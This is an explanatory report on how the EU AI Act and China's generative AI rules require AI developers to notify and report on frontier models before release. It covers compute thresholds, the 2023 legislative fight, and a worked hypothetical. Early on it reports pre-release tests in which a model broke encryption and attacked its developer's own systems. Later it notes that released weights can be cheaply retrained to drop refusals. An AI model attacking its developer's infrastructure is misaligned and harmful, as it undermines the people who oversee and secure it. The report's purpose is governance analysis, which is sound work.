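# Reporting frontier AI capabilities to regulators before deployment in the EU and China

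## Why regulators ask for reports before a model is released

Pre-deployment reporting means giving a public authority information about an AI model, or a service built on one, before users can access it. The European Union and China both require it. The EU's requirements come from the 2024 AI Act and concern large-scale risks from the most capable models. China's come mainly from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the 2023 Generative AI Measures), in force since August 2023, and mainly concern the content and data of services open to the public.

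Regulators ask for reports before release because a company can learn things about its new model that outside officials cannot. Once it has trained a large model, it can run it for months with the safeguards off and watch what it does. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) describes tests that the Chinese company MiniMax ran on its new model M4. The model broke modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before, and combined software flaws into attacks on the company's own systems. MiniMax restricted some of the model's capabilities in the public version, and the public learned all this because the company chose to announce it.

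The gap matters more because a company cannot always undo a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch it or switch it off, and a rude or false answer does limited damage in the meantime, but switching the model off does not recover data already stolen with its help. Some companies also publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why that step is nearly irreversible. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy has been deleted. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development altogether,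 but the point about copies does not depend on that aim.

### The basic terms and the two authorities

A frontier model is a general AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time, so which models qualify changes as new ones are released. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, none of which would qualify today. It also notes that only a handful of systems can be at the frontier at once.

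*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Stricter rules apply to systemic-risk models, and the law presumes that a model is one if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The provider, who is legally responsible for the model, is the person or body that develops it or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A bank that commissions a model and sells it under the bank's brand is therefore a provider, even if its staff wrote none of the code. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Chinese rules also put the duties on a provider, but of a service rather than a model.

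A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. Testers might give the model a command line inside a sealed copy of an office network, plant a flaw in the network, and count how often the model breaks in. The count depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability through tools, prompting or extra training. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

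In the EU, the reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, have models evaluated and fine providers, as *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explained before that date. In China, the lead regulator of generative AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC is a state body, but it shares its website with the office of a Communist Party commission on cybersecurity. Its local branches deal with many of the companies.

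### Five acts that people confuse

People loosely use "reporting a model to the government" for at least five different things a company can do. These differ in what the authority receives and in what happens if it then does nothing.

| Act | What the company does | What the authority then holds | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying | States that a model exists, or soon will, and falls under the rules | A name, and the facts that bring the model under the rules | The launch goes ahead |
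| Keeping documentation | Writes a technical file and keeps it current | Nothing, until it asks | The launch goes ahead |
| Submitting a report | Sends an account of risks, tests and safeguards without waiting for a request | The company's version | The launch goes ahead |
| Letting the authority test | Gives officials or their experts access to the model | Results of its own | The launch goes ahead |
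| Asking for permission | Applies, and waits | An application it can refuse | The launch waits |

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, goes through all five with its model, Heron, under rules like the EU's, followed by an added permission step.

In January Larkfield reserves chips for a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for the systemic-risk tier, or of learning that it will meet it. Larkfield already knows it will meet the condition. *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that training takes a lot of planning and that companies allocate computing power up front. Larkfield therefore sends the notification before its model, Heron, exists. The notification includes an estimate of the computing power, but not whether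 Heron can break into a network, because nobody knows that yet.

After training ends in June, Larkfield's testers give Heron 40 programs with planted flaws, and it exploits 6. That result belongs in the technical documentation, which under the European Commission's *Article 53* must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The AI Office receives this documentation only if it asks for it, so it may never see the result.

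In August the company submits a Model Report, which describes one model's risks, tests and safeguards under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. An official reads the figure without having to ask for it, along with Larkfield's reasons for thinking the risk tolerable. Larkfield writes the report itself, whether as a bare list of results or a sustained argument. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators might require the more demanding kind, a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the system is safe enough to deploy.

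The AI Office then asks for access. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when documents do not suffice to judge whether the provider is complying, or when the Office is investigating systemic risks. Access can run through an API (an interface by which one program uses another) and can extend to source code, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. Suppose the experts give Heron a debugger and let it retry after failures, and it exploits 19 of the 40. Larkfield reported its own result honestly, but its testers put less effort into elicitation. A careful reader of the Model Report might have suspected this from the description of the tools, but only a test could produce the figure of 19.

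So far, Larkfield could launch Heron once it had done its own part, without needing an answer from anyone. Under a permission rule, Heron stays off the market until an official agrees. A permission rule also differs from a power to step in. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the model remains on sale until the Commission acts.

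The label on a procedure is a poor guide to whether it grants permission or only puts information on record. In August 2026, a model from an information centre of China's water ministry cleared the country's generative AI procedure. The state newspaper China Daily reported this under the headline *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026), but the procedure's Chinese name, *bei'an*, means filing, or putting something on record.

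### The argument in four premises

The case for making developers report before release comes down to something like this:

1. The developer knows things about its model that bear on public safety.
2. It would not share enough of them unprompted.
3. The regulator can understand what it receives.
4. The regulator can act on it in time.

If all four conditions hold, a duty to report should prevent some harm. If developers would share enough anyway, the duty is merely unnecessary. If the developer knows little, or the regulator cannot understand the report or act on it, the duty produces paperwork and possibly false reassurance.

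MiniMax's tests are good evidence that developers can know important things about a model before release, but they don't always. A developer may skip the tests or run them badly, and a model may show an ability only after release, when outsiders connect it to tools that the developer never tried. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues thought the field was still a long way from a rigorous science of evaluation, and in 2026 Barnett still finds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also warn, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, that requiring developers to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some of them from testing rigorously. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to test, and the AI Act does require providers of systemic-risk models to run evaluations.

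Kolt and colleagues give four reasons a company might keep quiet: competitors might get hold of its secrets, its reputation might suffer, the disclosure might expose it to lawsuits, and it would face these risks alone if its rivals said nothing. Schuett and colleagues add that much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people, and might exceed anything the developer could pay. Some companies do volunteer information, however. MiniMax did, and Ma reports that its competitor DeepSeek has published a policy for managing the risks of its most advanced models. Such disclosures would make the second premise false only if they were complete, comparable across companies, and in officials' hands before launch. MiniMax described M4's hacking ability while presenting M4 as its new flagship, and a strong hacking record also helps advertise a model.

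Regulators need skilled staff to understand the reports they receive. Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives such reports to have the technical competence to draw conclusions from them, as well as secure storage, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Schuett and colleagues concede that much of the expertise sits in industry, but argue that judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate is much easier than writing detailed rules for them. That is plausible, and it would reduce the expertise regulators need, but they would still need some. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that calls for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Asking for reports assumes that officials will read them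 and can tell a sound report from an unsound one, whether the errors are deliberate or innocent. For example, an official who reads Heron's report correctly but takes its score of 6 out of 40 at face value will still misjudge Heron.

A regulator can act in time only if it has the legal power to intervene, is willing to use it, and gets the report long enough before the developer does something irreversible. If Larkfield sends its report hours before posting Heron's weights online, the regulator can later ask Larkfield to recall the model, but that request won't reach the people who downloaded it. A report timed to market release also comes too late if, before launch, thieves copy the weights or the model does damage inside the company that built it. M4's attacks on MiniMax's systems, for example, happened during development.

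A weaker argument for reporting applies even if officials can do nothing about the model being reported. Kolt and colleagues say the goals of reporting include improving industry practice, raising awareness of risks and informing regulation. They suggest that requiring developers to report evaluation results could discourage them from racing ahead at the expense of safety. An authority can also use what it learns from one model to shape its rules for the next. On this view, reporting does some good because it makes companies run tests and record the results, though it probably does less good once they conclude that nobody reads the reports.

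### What each authority wants to know

EU and Chinese regulators look for different information. EU lawmakers targeted systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The aims of the Chinese rules, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, are the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations. These aims are very broad, but Zou, in *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, finds that the emphasis is on services open to the public and above all on the safety and security of their content. A modest chatbot for the Chinese public therefore falls under the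 2023 Generative AI Measures, even though it is far below the EU's systemic-risk tier. A Chinese equivalent of Heron would fall outside the Measures if only Larkfield's own engineers used it, however capable it was. The Measures' breadth is reflected in the 1,245 generative AI services that had completed filing by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

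Chinese authorities are taking more interest in the models themselves. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that they have begun building a benchmark to evaluate model safety, though the concerns Chen names, such as data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers), are quite different from break-ins and broken encryption. If Heron were released to the public in both the EU and China, the official in Brussels would most want the result of 19 out of 40, while the official in Beijing would ask where the training text came from and what responses users get.

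## What was proposed for foundation models in 2023 and what became EU law

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for foundation models, the term EU lawmakers used in 2023 for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The draft classified AI by its intended purpose. For example, software meant to help judges interpret the law was high-risk, so its provider would have had to test and document it. This scheme had no obvious place for a model that can write a judgment, an advertisement and a computer program, because such a model has no single purpose. Kolt and colleagues cite the gap as a case of regulators being caught off guard because the industry knew more than they did.

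The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, approved its position in December 2022. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares this position with other texts. The Council wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to "general-purpose AI systems" that could end up in a high-risk use. It left the Commission to work out how in a later act, so providers could not tell from the Council's text what they would have to report. The European Parliament introduced duties specifically for foundation models. The legal blog Inside Privacy called these duties perhaps the most significant change from the two earlier drafts.

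### Parliament's plan for a public register

In June 2023, two months after the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI, Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file. The amendments added Article 28b, on foundation models, which had no counterpart in the Commission's text, according to the side-by-side comparison on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law.

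Article 28b covered every provider of a foundation model, whatever the model's size and whether the provider sold it, built it into a product or released it under an open-source licence. Providers had to meet all the requirements before release but did not need official approval. They had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks they could not remove. They also had to check their training data for bias and suitability, and test the model extensively during design and development. The text suggested involving independent experts in managing the risks and evaluating the model.

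The provider also had to enter the model in an EU database. Apart from names and contact details, an annex required it to describe:

- the data sources used in development;
- the model's capabilities and limitations, including foreseeable risks, the measures against them, and any risks that remained, with the reason the provider could not mitigate them;
- the computing power and training time, and other information about the model's size and power;
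- the model's performance, including on public or industry benchmarks;
- the results of relevant internal and external tests;
- the EU countries where the model was or had been available.

Parliament wanted the database to be free, public and machine-readable, so anyone could have read these entries. The amended article on the database assigned the entries for high-risk systems to their providers and to certain users, but did not mention the annex section on foundation models. But Article 28b required registration in that database, so Parliament seems to have intended that section to apply.

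Under Parliament's text, the hypothetical company Larkfield would have had to register the computing power behind Heron before launch and describe its own test result (6 of 40 planted flaws exploited). Outside experts could then have asked how hard Larkfield's testers had tried. Rivals and criminals could also have read the entry, and the annex made no exception for dangerous details. But it asked only for descriptions, so Larkfield could presumably have kept the most dangerous details vague.

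Three other information duties accompanied the register. Providers had to write technical documentation and instructions for the companies building on their models, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. They had to design models so that their energy use could be measured and logged. Providers of generative AI also had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

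The AI Office that Parliament proposed also differed from the present one. It would have been an independent body, with a management board made up of a voting representative from each member state's authority and a non-voting representative from the Commission. It would have held regular talks with foundation model providers and kept a record of large training runs, using its own guidelines on what counted as large. But Parliament's text did not require providers to tell the Office when they started a run, so until a model was registered, the Office could have recorded only the runs it heard about by other means. The final Act addresses this by requiring providers to give notice of models in the systemic-risk tier.

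### How ten providers scored against the draft

The day after the vote, researchers at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which tested how far companies already met Parliament's requirements. They found 22 requirements in the text and chose the 12 that outsiders could judge from public information. Three concerned data, two computing resources, four the model and three its deployment. They graded the flagship models of ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. Two researchers scored every model separately, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the whole team then settled the final scores.

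BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project and the company Hugging Face, came first with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) reported 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous ranked lowest, each with fewer than 10 points, according to Techzine's *Research*.

Providers did worst on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing, where many scored 0 or 1. Many listed the risks of their models, but few said what they had done about them or whether it had worked. None of the ten explained why it could not mitigate the remaining risks, an explanation the register would have required. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, considered the most concerning finding to be that providers did not report whether their safeguards worked. He said in Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's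 draft rules, study finds* (2023) that "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are."

Open and closed developers fell short in different areas. EleutherAI, which released its model openly, got 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources. Google got 11 of 12 for deployment, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can more easily monitor and influence how people use it.

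Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives 42 out of 48, so between them the two organisations were already doing most of what the 12 requirements covered. This is good evidence that meeting each requirement was technically possible, but weaker evidence that one company could meet them all, because a company selling access to its model may lose a lot by describing its training data, while an open project loses little.

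The scores also measured disclosure more than safety. A company that had tested its model thoroughly and told nobody would have scored as badly as one that hadn't tested it. That was a fair way to assess readiness for a public register, but it would be a poor test of compliance with the final Act, under which providers give most of the information to officials or business customers. The researchers wrote the grading scales themselves because Parliament had not said exactly what would count as compliance. They also warned that they had left out some of the most demanding requirements, so the scores understated how far providers had to go. The scores describe the companies as they were in June 2023, and the researchers later added a note saying so.

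### The objection from France, Germany and Italy

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. On 7 November 2023 Spain, as chair of the Council, proposed that the Commission alone should investigate foundation model providers and enforce their duties, with the power to require access to a model. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes an extra layer of rules for "high-impact" models, which would have to undergo adversarial evaluations, tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

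Later that month France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported on their joint paper, which proposed codes of conduct instead. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications. In a passage that TechInformed quotes, they wrote that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", and they opposed "un-tested norms".

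France, Germany and Italy still wanted developers to have to define model cards, which are documents giving basic information about a model. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes codes that would bind the companies that signed them, with no sanctions at first. The news agency Agence Europe reports that a European body would draw up guidelines and that companies would face penalties only after repeated breaches of the code.

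The argument about applications has some merit. An office can use the same model to summarise letters or to reject job applicants, and the second use is much more likely to harm someone. The complaint about untested norms was also reasonable, because the Stanford researchers had themselves found that standards for evaluating foundation models were still being developed. Parliament was therefore asking for test results before there was agreement on how to test.

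But a company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model usually doesn't know what was in the training data or what the model can do without its safeguards. The developer can find out much more easily. MiniMax's M4 attacked MiniMax's own systems before any customer had built an application that could be regulated. Regulators might not have learned much from model cards without penalties, either. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI had openly withheld the model's size, the hardware and how it built the training dataset, citing competition as well as safety. France and Germany also had their own developers to consider. Mistral is French, and Aleph Alpha, whose Luminous was among the three lowest scorers, is German.

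For a while a deal on graduated rules looked less likely, but negotiators settled how to regulate foundation models within the first 22 hours of the final talks, which began on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the codes of conduct.

Parliament got the binding duties it wanted. The negotiators even raised the maximum fine from the 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million in Parliament's text to 3% or €15 million, whichever is greater. But the final Act resembles Spain's proposal in that the Commission supervises models and a top tier faces stricter rules. France, Germany and Italy got a role for codes, but legal duties back them up, so a provider that rejects the Code of Practice must still show in another way that it complies.

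### What survived

Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024, and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) expressly replaced the amendments of June 2023. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) counts 25 requirements for general-purpose AI models in the final Act. Most require a provider to give information to public authorities or to companies building on the model. Only one requires the provider to disclose information to the public, in the form of a summary of the training data.

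Providers of models below the systemic-risk tier have only one obligation beyond disclosure, which concerns copyright. Providers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models, mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. When the Act entered into force, an estimated eight models from seven developers exceeded the 10^25 threshold. The Stanford group had wanted to define the upper tier by a model's demonstrated impact on the market, but the Act includes the number of users as only one of several alternative criteria.

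The two texts cover largely the same information but differ in who receives it. Bommasani and colleagues think the change of audience matters because it is much less clear how a disclosure will lead to action when few people see it. They also regret that the Act gives independent auditors no right of access to models and has no channel for users and other outsiders to report harm. The Code partly fills these gaps. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, unless an equally safe model is already available.

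In the table, "technical file" means the documentation under Article 53.

| Information Parliament wanted in 2023 | Fate | Position under the 2024 Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in a public register for every model | Dropped | Providers notify the Commission, and only about systemic-risk models |
| Data sources, and a public summary of copyrighted training data | Kept | Providers publish one summary of the training data, without a special focus on copyright |
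| Capabilities and limitations | Narrowed | In the technical file and in information for companies building on the model |
| Foreseeable risks, safeguards and remaining risks | Moved to the Code | Signatories describe them in the Model Report for a systemic-risk model, and publish a summary only where necessary |
| Computing power, training time and model size | Narrowed | In the technical file |
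| Benchmark and test results | Narrowed | In the technical file; for systemic-risk models, signatories also cover their evaluations in the Model Report |
| Energy use | Kept | In the technical file |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Narrowed | Still compulsory, except for free and open-source models below the systemic-risk tier |
| Ten years' storage of the documentation | Moved to the Code | Signatories keep it for at least ten years after release |

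The exemption for free and open-source models also covers the technical file. So the AI Office may have no file to request for a small open model that Parliament would have put in the register, though the provider must still publish the summary of training data.

### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its provisions applied later. The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model released on or after that date. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

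In December 2026, therefore, the AI Office can demand the technical file for a model released in August 2025, while the provider of a model released in July 2025 has eight more months to make it comply. This difference probably matters little for frontier risk, since models that old are well behind the frontier. The Code was also due by 2 May 2025 under the Act, but it came out only in July, a few weeks before the duties began.

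The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act. Parliament's position dates from 16 June 2026, and the Council should be able to approve it unchanged, according to a Council of the EU paper (2026). The law's stated subject is simplifying how the AI rules are implemented, which doesn't suggest new reporting duties for models but doesn't rule out changes to existing ones. A provider preparing its documents now should therefore work from the amended Act rather than the 2024 wording.

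## Which models must be notified to the European Commission, and when

A general-purpose AI model can enter the AI Act's systemic-risk tier, which places extra duties on its provider, in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Or the Commission may designate it after deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities.

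The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as the best models improve, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, because a company can calculate the number of operations before training, when the model's capabilities can't yet be measured.

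The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission makes exceptions for models with narrow abilities, so a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that can only transcribe speech would not have to notify the Commission about it.

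Designation is meant for models that the compute threshold misses. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. In a later FAQ, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

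### When the two weeks start

A provider may know months in advance that a large model will meet the condition, and the two-week deadline starts when the provider knows this.

Suppose Larkfield's model Heron has 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Larkfield trains it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore about

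6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Larkfield reserved enough chips for 4 × 10^25 operations, which leaves a margin for restarts. At 5 × 10^23 operations a day, training takes 72 days and reaches the 10^25 threshold on day 20. Larkfield can calculate this before training starts.

In the guidelines, the Commission tells providers to do just that. They should estimate the total before starting the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they should notify within two weeks. The calendar might look like this:

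| Date | Day of training | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | – | Larkfield estimates 3.6 × 10^25 operations |
| 26 January | – | Last day to notify, on the Commission's reading |
| 1 April | 1 | Training starts |
| 20 April | 20 | The running total reaches 10^25 |
| 4 May | 34 | Last day to notify if only the actual crossing counted |
| 11 June | 72 | Training ends |

The Commission's reading requires notification 14 weeks earlier than a rule based on the actual crossing, under which training could be almost half finished before Larkfield had to tell anyone. The exact date is open to some argument, because the guidelines call for an estimate before the run starts but don't specify how long before. If Larkfield put off its calculation until 31 March, it might claim to have until 14 April, which is still six days before the crossing. But a company that reserved the chips in January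 would struggle to show that it only learned the size of the run in March. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and Larkfield might also object on that basis. But the European Commission says that some duties, including notification, apply while a model intended for the market is being developed. A model that a company intends to keep for its own use raises separate questions.

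If a company has signed the Code of Practice, notifying early also brings forward the deadline for confirming its Framework, the standing document on how it manages systemic risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to confirm their Framework within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release. If Larkfield notifies on 26 January, it must confirm its Framework by 23 February, more than a month before Heron's training starts.

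Providers whose estimates fall below the threshold should keep counting training operations, even after release. If Larkfield trains a smaller model with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds another 3 × 10^24 a year after launch, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and Larkfield has to notify the Commission. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's life, so companies can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

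### What the notice contains, and how to dispute it

The notice can be short. The Commission wants the estimated number of operations to two significant figures, and how the provider estimated it. Larkfield could report 3.6 × 10^25 and show the multiplication above. Test results come later, in documents such as the Model Report. Providers submit notices through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The provider's duties date back to when the model met the condition.

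A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks, but it then tells the Commission much more than a provider that accepts the classification. The most promising argument is that the model won't match the most advanced models. The provider has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training data.

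Larkfield can't show that Heron presents no systemic risk by saying it has good safeguards. If Heron could help someone break into a hospital network once its filters failed, it still presents the risk, and the filters are part of how Larkfield must manage it. The guidelines allow that a model with high-impact capabilities might present no systemic risk for some other reason, but they don't give an example.

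Such arguments are harder to make when notification is early. In January Larkfield cannot yet test Heron, so it can only extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission says it will judge whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Read literally, this means it would compare Heron with the best models available in January, even if much stronger ones are on sale when Heron launches in August.

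A provider that disputes the classification must still meet its duties while the Commission considers its arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and give the provider access to the file.

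Article 52 provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission itself designated under Annex XIII, not of those that entered the tier because of their compute. Heron could therefore stay in the tier long after it stopped being one of the most advanced models, unless the Commission changes the threshold or finds another way to remove it.

### How well training compute stands in for capability

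Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which a company can estimate before training begins. A test of hacking ability could be far more informative about Heron, but it could not provide that information as early as January. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy when it explains its 10^23 rule of thumb, and the same weakness matters more at 10^25, where the extra duties begin.

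A smaller model can fall below the compute threshold and still be dangerous. For example, a developer could train a model with 30 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. If better data and training methods let it match the most advanced models, it has high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them, and Article 52 as worded would require the developer to notify the Commission. But the Commission says in a footnote to its guidelines that, for now, the duty applies only when a developer exceeds the compute threshold or makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. So the developer apparently doesn't have to report the model, and the Commission would have to discover it without being notified before it could designate it.

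It is harder to say how common such models are. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names three developments that undermine compute thresholds, namely greater efficiency, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) states that Chinese developers have built open models close to the frontier at a fraction of US compute costs. That is good evidence that developers can approach frontier capability while spending much less, but a fraction of a very large training run may still exceed 10^25 operations.

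The threshold also excludes computation used to run a model after training. Heron needs roughly 8 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. If it produced 10 million tokens while attempting a single break-in, it would use 8 × 10^18 operations, which would be less than a millionth of the threshold even if they counted. Yet the extra effort can change what a model achieves, as when outside experts raised Heron's score from 6 to 19 without training it further. The Commission can take tools and autonomy into account when it designates a model, but it first has to learn what the model can do with them.

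A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the new model. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications were that large.

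This rule depends on how much training someone adds, whatever its purpose. If Larkfield published Heron's weights, a group could use 10^22 operations to train Heron to obey requests it used to refuse. That is less than a thousandth of the limit, so the group would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission justifies the high limit partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Larkfield would therefore need to consider what others could do to Heron before publishing the weights, since it would have little control afterwards.

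### Whether to move the threshold

As the industry grows, a fixed threshold will also cover more and more models that are far from the frontier. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement accompanying the chapter in July 2025, they warned that estimates pointed to hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. One company may have a dozen such models, so the number of providers should grow more slowly, though it could still far exceed 15.

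The chairs suggested several remedies:

- updating the threshold;
- setting up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption;
- exploring thresholds based on capability or other factors besides compute;
- announcing enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

Raising the compute threshold would be simplest, but it would worsen the problem of small, capable models. At a threshold of 10^26, Heron would drop out of the tier unless the Commission designated it, even though it can exploit 19 of the 40 flaws. A better process for contesting classification would keep Heron in the tier while releasing weaker models, but officials would have to judge each case individually, possibly hundreds in all. Capability thresholds come closest to what the Act is meant to measure, though a provider might not know it had crossed one until training was well under way.

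Under Article 51, a single classification triggers both the notice and the expensive duties. A sensible compromise would be to use a low compute threshold for the notice, which costs a company very little, and a capability test for the other duties. The chairs' proposal on enforcement priorities comes closest to separating the two, since companies would still send notices while the Commission concentrated on the strongest models.

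The Commission can change the threshold without proposing a new law, by adopting a delegated act under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must do so when technological developments make a change necessary. In October 2025 its research centre published six studies on general-purpose models, including work on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) considered another possible criterion, how widely people use a model, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

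The 10^25 threshold and the 2025 guidelines nevertheless still appear to be in force in early December 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. By May, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page described the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no Digital Omnibus changes to Article 52, which sets out the notification procedure.

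### How many models the Commission knows about

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public list and no official count of notifications. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission would not say which versions of models were available in the EU. In 2025, the Code's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of systemic-risk models, but they were not speaking for the Commission.

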